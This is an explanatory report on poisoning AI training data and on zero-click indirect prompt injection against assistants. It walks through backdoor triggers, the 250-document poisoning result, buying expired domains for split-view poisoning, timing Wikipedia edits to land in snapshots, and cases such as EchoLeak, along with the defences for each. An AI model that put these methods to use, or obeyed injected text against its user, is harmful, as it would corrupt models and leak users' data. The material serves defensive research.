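# Data poisoning of AI training sets and zero-click attacks on AI assistants

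## What data poisoning and zero-click attacks are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants malicious content in the data that a developer trains an AI model on, or in a collection of documents that the model draws on when it answers. In a zero-click attack on an AI assistant, the attacker hides instructions in an email, file, invitation or web page that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them without the victim clicking or approving anything. Both attacks use text, or sometimes images, and neither requires breaking into the machines that run the model.

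### How a language model learns and what it reads

Most of the AI systems in this report are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their output depends on their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on their context, the text they receive as input for a given answer.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model text, mostly from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. Efficient training of a model with 520 billion weights may take 11 trillion tokens, according to an estimate cited in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). That is far more than any team of people could check. Post-training then turns the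 pretrained model into an assistant. The model learns to imitate example answers that people wrote. People also compare pairs of its answers, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards the kind they preferred. Post-training sets are much smaller and of higher quality than the web, though they may come from many outside contributors.

In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed after training and only the context changes. The context usually begins with the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever runs the product, followed by the user's request. Increasingly, it also includes text that neither of them wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and copies them into the context before the model answers. An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to read mail, browse, run code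 or change files. Agents typically work in a loop. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this loop as one in which the model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool, and gets the result back as further context for the next step. If a user asks an agent to deal with the morning's mail, the text of those messages enters the context.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

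Researchers use "poisoning" loosely. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers apply it only to attackers who alter training data and leave the training to the victim, while others include attackers who train a corrupted model themselves and give it to the victim. The review calls these data poisoning and model poisoning, respectively. The two attacks require very different access. Someone who can publish a web page may be able to poison data, whereas model poisoning generally requires a victim who accepts a model, or changes to one, from the attacker.

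The crudest goal of data poisoning is to make a model worse at everything until nobody can use it. The earliest attacks had this goal. The first known one, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters with training examples of spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the retrained filters blocked legitimate mail too. Operators can usually catch this damage because ordinary performance figures drop.

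A backdoor is much harder to notice because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first one, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled them as a class of their choice. The classifier learned to put any picture with the patch into that class. In a language model, the trigger might be a phrase and the behaviour might be compliance with a request the model would otherwise refuse. A standard evaluation tends to miss the backdoor because the test questions don't contain the trigger.

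Fendley and colleagues note that an attacker can use a sentence's syntax as the trigger instead of a fixed string, or can select every text on a subject such as politics without adding any special cue. Somebody has to get an arbitrary code word into the model's input later, but users will supply the trigger themselves if it is a subject they already raise.

An attacker may also want to plant a false belief, so that the model answers wrongly about one company or drug but normally about everything else. The nearest category in the NIST taxonomy is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. The line between a false belief and a backdoor triggered by a particular subject is blurry, and its exact position matters little.

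An attack can also combine these goals by making general degradation depend on a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that wrote gibberish after a trigger and ordinary text otherwise. At every model size they tried, 250 poisoned documents were enough. With that number fixed, the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that is poisoned, falls as the training set grows.

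### How researchers score a backdoor

Souly and colleagues used three measures for another of their backdoors, which made a model switch from English to German. Attack success rate is the percentage of outputs that show the planted behaviour when the input contains the trigger. Clean accuracy is the percentage that do not show it when the input has no trigger. Near-trigger accuracy is the percentage that do not show it when the input contains a similar but different cue.

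Suppose a tester runs 200 English prompts through a poisoned model three times. The model switches to German on 190 prompts with the trigger added, on 30 with a lookalike trigger added, and on two with nothing added.

- Attack success rate: 190 / 200 = 95%
- Clean accuracy: (200 − 2) / 200 = 99%
- Near-trigger accuracy: (200 − 30) / 200 = 85%

Higher is better for the attacker on all three measures. The 85% is weak because the model has learned the cue imprecisely. The other 15% of prompts with a lookalike cue set off the backdoor by accident, which gives the developer a chance to hear about it.

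Clean accuracy in this sense measures only whether the model avoids the planted behaviour on clean inputs, so the model in the example could score 99% and still have become worse at arithmetic. Fendley and colleagues use a broader measure, clean performance, which is how closely the poisoned model matches the original on unpoisoned data. Attack success rate also has a broader use. In studies of injected instructions, which may involve no trigger and no training, it is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

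### Indirect prompt injection

Zero-click attacks on assistants rely on a different technique, prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) defines a direct injection as one in which the adversarial text is in the input that someone gives the model directly, such as a user message. In an indirect injection, the text is in outside content that later becomes part of the context, such as a web page, an email or a tool response. The victim of an indirect injection is usually the person using the model.

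Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first full statement of the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that once a product retrieves text from elsewhere, anyone who controls some of that text can influence the model without access to the product, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The attacker can put instructions on a public page and promote it with search-engine tricks, email them to an assistant that processes mail, or get users to paste them in unknowingly. In Microsoft's Edge browser, where a sidebar let the Bing chatbot read the current page, instructions affected the model even when they were invisible to the reader.

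The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications that the researchers built on the model GPT-4. The researchers described consequences including data theft and a worm that spreads when mail assistants send the injected text to new recipients. They also described persistence, in which the injection copies itself into an assistant's stored memory and comes back in later sessions. The demonstrations were qualitative, showing that such attacks were possible but not how often they would succeed.

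Attackers have more to gain from targeting agents, because an injected instruction can change what the system does as well as what it writes. The instruction can influence which tool the model selects, what values it passes to the tool and how it interprets the output.

### What "zero-click" means

The term "zero-click" comes from phone security and is older than AI assistants. In a typical zero-click phone exploit, the attacker sends a message containing malformed data. The phone processes the message on arrival, and a bug in the processing code lets the attacker in without the owner touching the device. A one-click attack requires the victim to follow a link or open a file. A zero-click attack on an AI assistant does not require the victim to click, open or approve anything beyond normal use of the assistant.

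People can reasonably dispute whether an attack that needs no action "beyond normal use" should be called zero-click. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of a flaw in the workplace assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, classes the attack as zero-click because it needed no user action beyond Copilot processing an email. But the paper also assumes that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot something, and the data leaks when Copilot answers such a question. By the standard used for phones, asking a question counts as interaction. An employee who never used Copilot would have been safe from this attack, and the attacker had to wait for a question that brought the planted email into Copilot's context.

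The label "zero-click" can be defended because the victim does nothing with the attacker's message and need not know it exists. The victim only asks the assistant questions, which is its normal use. Advice about suspicious links helps somewhat against one-click attacks but not against these. The looser sense of the term therefore seems more useful, provided it is clear that the user still has to ask the assistant something. Some systems would meet even the strict standard. For example, a model that automatically screens incoming mail, a case Greshake and colleagues already mentioned, reads the attacker's text without anyone asking it anything.

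Zero-click attacks on AI assistants also differ from those on phones in a way that matters more for defence. A phone maker can correct the faulty code, but a model that follows an instruction in an email is applying what it learned in post-training, which is to follow instructions, to the wrong text.

### What joins the two attacks and what separates them

A language model takes in text from strangers and has no reliable boundary between data and instructions. The system prompt, user request and tool results reach it as one sequence, with markers showing where each part begins. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that the same attention mechanism (which relates each token to the others) processes all the parts, and nothing in the architecture keeps them separate. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which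 a database runs a stranger's data as a command. Programmers can counter SQL injection with strict rules about the form of the input. Reddy and Gujral doubt that any such check will be reliable for prompts, because natural language has no fixed form to check against.

Training has a similar gap. The pretraining algorithm treats every document as an example of text to predict, with no separate way to handle material the model should know about but not imitate. Vassilev and colleagues make their point about data and instructions for models in use. Applying it to training extends their argument, but it explains why a poisoned document can take effect without any software bug.

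Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, while an injection changes only its input. Most of the practical differences between the two attacks follow from this.

| | Poisoned training data | Indirect prompt injection, including zero-click attacks |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The model's weights | The model's input; the weights stay the same |
| When the attacker acts | Before or during training | After release, at any time |
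| Who is affected | Potentially every user of the model and of products built on it; for a backdoor, those whose input contains the trigger | Those whose assistant reads the planted content |
| How long it lasts | Until further training removes it or the developer replaces the model | Usually one task or conversation, unless the content enters a memory or stays in a source that the assistant reads again |
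| How to repair it | Find the poisoned data and retrain, or train further and test whether the behaviour has gone | Delete the content; change the software around the model; restrict what the model can read and do |

An attacker who wants quick results will probably prefer injection. Greshake and colleagues considered their attack conceptually similar to backdoors, but noted that injection takes less technical skill, costs less, and requires almost no control over the model or knowledge of it. Poisoning can have wide, lasting effects, but it is much less certain to work because the attacker has to guess what data a developer will collect and then wait for a training run.

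Repair is also easier after an injection than after poisoning. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers had to do nothing. A poisoned model can't be corrected as quickly, because the planted behaviour is spread through the same weights that hold everything else the model learned. However, a software patch like the one for EchoLeak closes only a particular route. The model can still mistake data for instructions, and another route may be open.

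### Where NIST places them

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2, 2025 edition) sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Data poisoning is a training-stage attack that requires "training data control", the ability to insert or modify training examples. Indirect prompt injection is a deployment-stage attack that requires "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model takes in while it runs. Attackers can use either to disrupt a system, make it produce what they want or expose private data, so their goals don't distinguish the two. The taxonomy's categories concern what an attacker can do. Its index has no entry for zero-click attacks, which are defined by requiring no action from the victim.

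Planting a document in the collection behind a retrieval system is data poisoning in the everyday sense, and Vassilev and colleagues use the phrase "knowledge base poisoning", but they classify it as indirect prompt injection. That classification fits the mechanism, because the model's weights never change, but the effects resemble those of both kinds of attack. The document can stay in the collection for months and reach everyone whose question retrieves it, and it need not contain an instruction, since a false statement may be enough. Memory poisoning, which plants content in the notes an assistant keeps between conversations, is similarly mixed, though it will often affect a single user. If somebody finds the planted entry, deleting it keeps it out of any later context.

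## How malicious documents get into training data

Most open pretraining sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that collects web pages about once a month using a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and all of the documents in two others, FineWeb and DCLM. Commercial developers also run their own crawlers but don't publish what those crawlers fetch or keep, so researchers have mostly had to study this route through the open corpora.

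### From a web page to a training set

An outsider can put up a website and hope that a crawler finds it. Graf and colleagues studied the cheaper method of posting comments under other people's articles. To avoid harming real sites, they swapped planted text into saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the steps that produced Dolma 3.

The first step is the crawl. The attacker chooses the text and where to post it, but the site's owner decides whether to accept comments or block crawlers, and the crawler's operator decides which pages to visit. Researchers detected a comment section on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Comments are generally in the page by then, but automated advertisements are not, so an attacker who bought advertisements could get text onto thousands of sites but not into the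 corpus.

Extraction software then strips out menus and other boilerplate to leave the main text. The planted comments, short question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, survived this step 71.9% of the time.

Filtering removes far more pages. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, so about 5.5% got through all three. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, so most of the loss has little to do with the planted text. An attacker can't change the filters but can download the published ones and test drafts against them.

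Multiplying the stages gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To place the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need roughly 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 successful posts. That figure is probably optimistic. The researchers drew their pages from an existing crawl, so the estimate holds only if the crawler returns to them, and it leaves out spam protection that a saved page doesn't show. It also counts a long page with one short planted comment as a poisoned document, though such a page may have less effect than a document written for the purpose.

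Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. It made no difference to the planted comments, presumably because the articles around them differed. It is more effective against an attacker who serves the same few pages under many addresses.

The developer then mixes the sources, deciding how much of each to use and whether to repeat any. An outsider can't change these proportions but can target a source that developers are known to favour. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Yet it is in virtually every pretraining mixture and often gets extra weight, according to *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024).

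Finally, the collection becomes a fixed snapshot. If a site owner deletes a planted comment a week after the crawl, the copy in the snapshot remains.

### How much planted text the filters stop

The comments in that study were fluent and looked ordinary. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters do better against text that is plainly wrong. They used the output of tools that opponents of AI have deployed against crawlers. One, Poison Fountain, serves readable text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages filled with randomly generated prose. Three annotators checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand and found at least one error, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 68% of them.

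The researchers then rebuilt three published text-cleaning pipelines and measured how much of each kind of material survived.

| Material | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM-baseline pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes text (generator trained on web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
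| Text already accepted into FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

DCLM-baseline's 0.1% looks like a success until one sees that the same pipeline kept only 1.2% of text from FineWeb. The rule that removed most Poison Fountain text removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate, because both contain many "words" without letters. Scored on its own, DCLM-baseline's quality classifier put 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, against 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. (The low rates for unfiltered pages partly reflect language, since only 28.1% of them were in English.)

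A document's layout affected whether it passed the filters more than its truth did. When the researchers rebuilt another maze tool and changed a single formatting property, the share of its output that passed the FineWeb pipeline fell from 91.9% to 16.4%. They also ran three published poisoning attacks through the filters, and each poisoned set passed at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of its clean counterpart. Developers built these filters to remove junk, so they can't count on them as a defence against someone who writes well.

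Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also searched a real corpus, the parts of FineWeb that came from two crawls. Among more than 443 million documents, they found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in those crawls, so one survivor is about what would be expected from the rebuilt pipeline. The researchers did not train a model on such text, so their search does not show whether it would affect one.

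### Split-view poisoning

An attacker who plants comments has to guess which pages will end up in the corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that avoid this guesswork.

Many image datasets are too large, or too risky under copyright and privacy law, to distribute as files. The maintainer instead publishes a list of web addresses, each with a caption, and users download the images themselves. The maintainer may have seen a harmless picture at an address in 2021, but a user who downloads from that address in 2023 may get something else. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

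Expired domains make the attack easy. When a domain's holder stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve any image at the addresses listed in the dataset. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar would sell. For $1,000, an attacker could control 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each dataset according to the paper's text, or 0.01% to 0.61% according to its table. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even COYO-700M, which came out during the study, had 0.1% of its images on expired domains on the day of release, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its maintainers spent collecting it.

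Carlini and colleagues estimated that controlling 0.01% of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M would cost $60 a year, or about 0.15 cents per image.

- Images controlled: 408,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,800
- Cost per image: $60 / 40,800 ≈ $0.0015

An attacker who wants a specific result pays more, because the captions are fixed. To make a model label an unrelated picture as an apple, the attacker needs addresses whose captions already mention apples, and then serves that picture from them. The researchers simulated this for ten target labels with 1,000 images each, on domains costing at most $1,000 in total, or up to $0.10 an image and $100 a target.

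Researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures with text. The attack worked for 60% of the targets, although each required changing only about 0.00025% of the dataset. A second version, meant to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene, worked for 90% of its targets.

An old dataset is a useful target only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them, and found none.

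Buying expired domains is a narrower route into language models' training data than these figures might suggest. It works when a dataset's users download the content again from the original sites, which is typical of image-and-caption data. If a text corpus includes the text itself, someone who buys an expired domain after the corpus is released can't change that text.

### Front-running a snapshot

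Wikipedia distributes the text of its articles, and its volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. However, developers train on periodic snapshots, so a malicious edit only needs to survive until the snapshot software copies the article. Carlini and colleagues use the term "front-running" for making the edit just before that happens.

At the time of the study, the English edition began a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a speed that hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. The attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach a given article:

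predicted copy time ≈ start of this snapshot + (last copy time − start of last snapshot)

If the last snapshot started at midnight and copied the article at 05:00, and the new one starts at 02:00, the predicted copy time is 07:00. Wikipedia doesn't publish when it copied each article, but it does publish the time of every edit. The copy time must fall between the last edit included in a snapshot and the first one left out, and edits to neighbouring articles narrow that range.

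Most predictions fell within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time. In 18 months of edit history, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. The estimate is cautious about timing because it counts any edit that might have come too late as a failure, and it assumes only one attempt per article. It doesn't account for rate limits and bans on suspicious accounts, which would probably stop anyone from editing millions of articles but would be less of an obstacle to editing a few hundred.

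Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia the researchers examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The share of an edition that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing more predictable, and developers of models for those languages tend to rely more on Wikipedia. The researchers made no edits, so these figures are estimates from public records.

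### Defences, their costs and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues proposed that dataset maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The user's download software then discards any file that doesn't match its published hash. This stops the attack if the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker replaced the image.

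Rejecting images that don't match their original hashes also discards harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched. Site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest for ordinary reasons, so a user who checked hashes would have to throw away about 62% of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a different image that passes the check.

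After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets (CC3M, CC12M and four in the LAION family) began publishing hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular download tool, an option to check them. Checking is still optional, however, and three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Wikipedia could blunt front-running by copying its articles in random order. If the copying took 24 hours and editors needed 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, an attacker who couldn't predict when an article would be copied would fail on roughly 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90% of articles. The attacker could still use new accounts to repeat an edit after each reversion. A more thorough remedy is to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. On English Wikipedia, this would catch 90% of bad edits,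 compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. It depends on editors noticing the change, which they may not do if the page gets little attention or the edit looks reasonable. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that it changed the procedure.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl as a whole, since it has no trusted original to compare it with and nobody moderates the web. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, or giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without logging in.

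Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and deal with attempts to manipulate their training data. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, under an amendment that the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

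### Narrower entrances

Anyone with an account can upload files to public code repositories. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the cleaning pipeline of StarCoder2, a code model trained on public repositories, and 93.6% survived, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. Of the files checked by hand, 66.5% had errors before filtering, and 65.2% of those that survived had errors. The filter evidently checked whether the code was well formed, not whether it worked. But the researchers assumed that the code would reach repositories, and they did not trace any from a repository into a finished training set.

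Model hubs, where people share models and datasets, also let outsiders upload files. The attacker has to persuade a developer to use a poisoned dataset, or take over the account of someone developers already trust. Checking a file's hash gives only limited protection. In *File checksums*, a discussion on the hub Hugging Face, a user named jwkirchenbauer asked for a way to verify a large download, and a staff member replied that the site already stores such files under their SHA-256 hashes. A matching hash confirms that the download is intact, but a dataset poisoned before upload will also match. There is much less evidence for this route than for poisoning through web crawls.

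Contractors who write or rate post-training examples work on small sets, so each bad example has more influence. An attacker has to get hired as a contractor, or bribe or hack one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider this less practical than poisoning the web, because companies often check these sets by hand. Researchers have tested poisoned instruction and preference data, but their experiments generally start with the bad examples already in the set, so they are better evidence of the damage than of an attacker's chances of getting the examples in. Automatic text filters wouldn't make up for a careless reviewer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested three published attacks, including one that poisons preference data, and the filtering pipelines treated that attack's poisoned and clean examples much alike.

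Poisoning user feedback takes even less access. If a developer trains on the ratings that people give in a chat product, anyone with an account can add to the training data, and someone with many accounts can add a lot. The preference-data experiments suggest that hostile ratings could do harm. Outsiders can't easily tell how many would get past a company's checks, because companies seldom disclose which ratings they train on.

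Developers increasingly use one model to write or rewrite training data for another, so an attacker who has influenced the first model or its source material may indirectly affect the second. A model can also pass on traits that are not visible in the text it generates. Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on several kinds of planted text. Rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted false or slanted claims kept their meaning.

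## How many poisoned documents a model needs to see

To change a model, an attacker must place enough poisoned documents in its training set. Until 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining data generally expressed this amount as a percentage of the training set. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data.

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues derived a common rule of thumb in 2022 of about 20 training tokens per parameter (another word for a weight). By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. To poison 0.1% of them, an attacker would need 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For the 11-trillion-token training set in the NIST estimate, the attacker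 would need about 6.5 million documents.

But larger models also learn more from each example, which might make up for the dilution of poisoned documents in a larger training set. Souly and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew.

### The 72 models

The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. In separate runs, they trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

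Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random tokens. A model that learns to predict such documents learns to produce nonsense after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests at that stage, because a model that has had only pretraining hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

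They measured the nonsense by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had every model continue 300 unseen extracts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

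The attack failed at every size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250. By the end of training, 250 documents had raised perplexity by more than 200 in all the models. The amount of poison was tiny:

- Poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- Share of the 13B model's data: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%
- Share of the 600M model's data: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

The table compares this with what an attacker would need if success required 0.1% of the data.

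| Model size | Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes, but not identical. The AI company Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of perplexity during training. With 250 documents, perplexity began to climb about 45% of the way through training for the 2B model, 55% to 60% for the 7B and 13B models, and 75% for the 600M model. Because the poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, the models had seen roughly 110, 140 to 150, and 190 of them, respectively, by those points. These figures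 are consistent with the failure of attacks using 100 documents. The smallest model needed the most exposure, the opposite of what the percentage assumption predicts. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes nearly coincided.

### Density, order and later clean training

Pretraining dozens of models is expensive, so the researchers tested other factors on Pythia, a family of open models with publicly released copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through its pretraining, with some poisoned data added. They used the English-to-German backdoor, which causes a more specific change than making the model produce nonsense.

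The training algorithm processes a batch of examples, 1,024 in Pythia's case, and then adjusts the model's weights once, which is called a gradient step. The researchers varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of the batch was poisoned. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates across overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, whether poisoned batches came at every step or every fifth step.

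The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of gradient steps on poisoned data, so putting more of the examples in the same step may make each one less effective. They leave the question for others to investigate. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment, with fully poisoned batches, the German backdoor was strong after only four steps. Those steps contained about 4,100 poisoned examples, so the amount of poison in each step presumably matters too.

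Poisoned documents should rarely share a batch in a real attack on pretraining data. If the 13B model's batches held about 2.1 million tokens, as Pythia's did, its training would take about 124,000 steps, and only about one batch in 500 would contain any of the 250 poisoned documents. Almost every poisoned document would be the only one in its gradient step. If the hypothesis is right, this could explain why the number of documents predicts success so well.

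The researchers also used fully poisoned batches to test whether the timing of the poison matters. They added these batches after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, keeping the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) the same. Four batches were enough at each point, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand did not protect the model.

Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly. Over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, the attack success rate fell from near 100% at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In a run that poisoned Pythia close to the end of its pretraining, the model soon stopped reacting to lookalike triggers, while its response to the real one declined only gradually. An attacker whose documents appear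 early in training may therefore end up with a weaker backdoor that people are less likely to set off by accident.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

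The researchers used a program to search for simple formulas that fitted these results. For Llama it found:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*), where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* is the number of poisoned examples

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset 100 times as large. The formula only summarizes the range tested, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

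They repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. A version of the German backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate affected the number needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In the smallest dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. Outsiders generally don't know the learning rate, so an attacker can't be sure how many poisoned examples will be enough.

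The order of the data also mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The Llama attack worked best when the poison was spread throughout the data. When all of it came first, a long run of clean examples then reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. The finding that the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome therefore applies to poison mixed in at random. Random mixing is a reasonable assumption for web pages, but less so for a batch of examples from a single contractor, which a developer might use all at once.

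### How far the figure of 250 extends

The gibberish backdoor is close to harmless, and nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors in code or get past a model's safety training than to make a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that stealing data requires a much more complex behaviour than producing nonsense.

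The models were also small, and no published pretraining experiment seems to have repeated the test above 13 billion parameters. In an 11-trillion-token training set, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the data, roughly one-fortieth of the lowest share tested. The study varied the number of training tokens per parameter only in the 600M and 2B models, and only from half to twice the usual amount.

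None of the 72 models went through post-training. To simulate it on a small scale, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia and GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers. This cut the German backdoor's success rate to near zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut it to below 30% in GPT-3.5. But this training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor could do only by luck.

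Document length is another reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold. The main experiments varied the number of poisoned documents but not their length. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain perhaps 12,000 tokens instead of 420,000 and might not work as well.

Experiments suggest that the number depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that 250 documents never made an agent run the attacker's command, and that 2,500 did so on fewer than 2% of prompts, even with 32 tries per prompt. They ran each of these configurations only once. They also tested the agents after clean post-training, so the models may never have learned the backdoor, or may have learned it and then lost it.

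*SilentCall* (2026) examined hidden tool calls in agents, using 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Success was again predicted by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the dataset, but many more were needed. No backdoor reached a 90% attack success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes earlier attacks on language models that needed only tens of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* also found that clean data can help the attacker, because it teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

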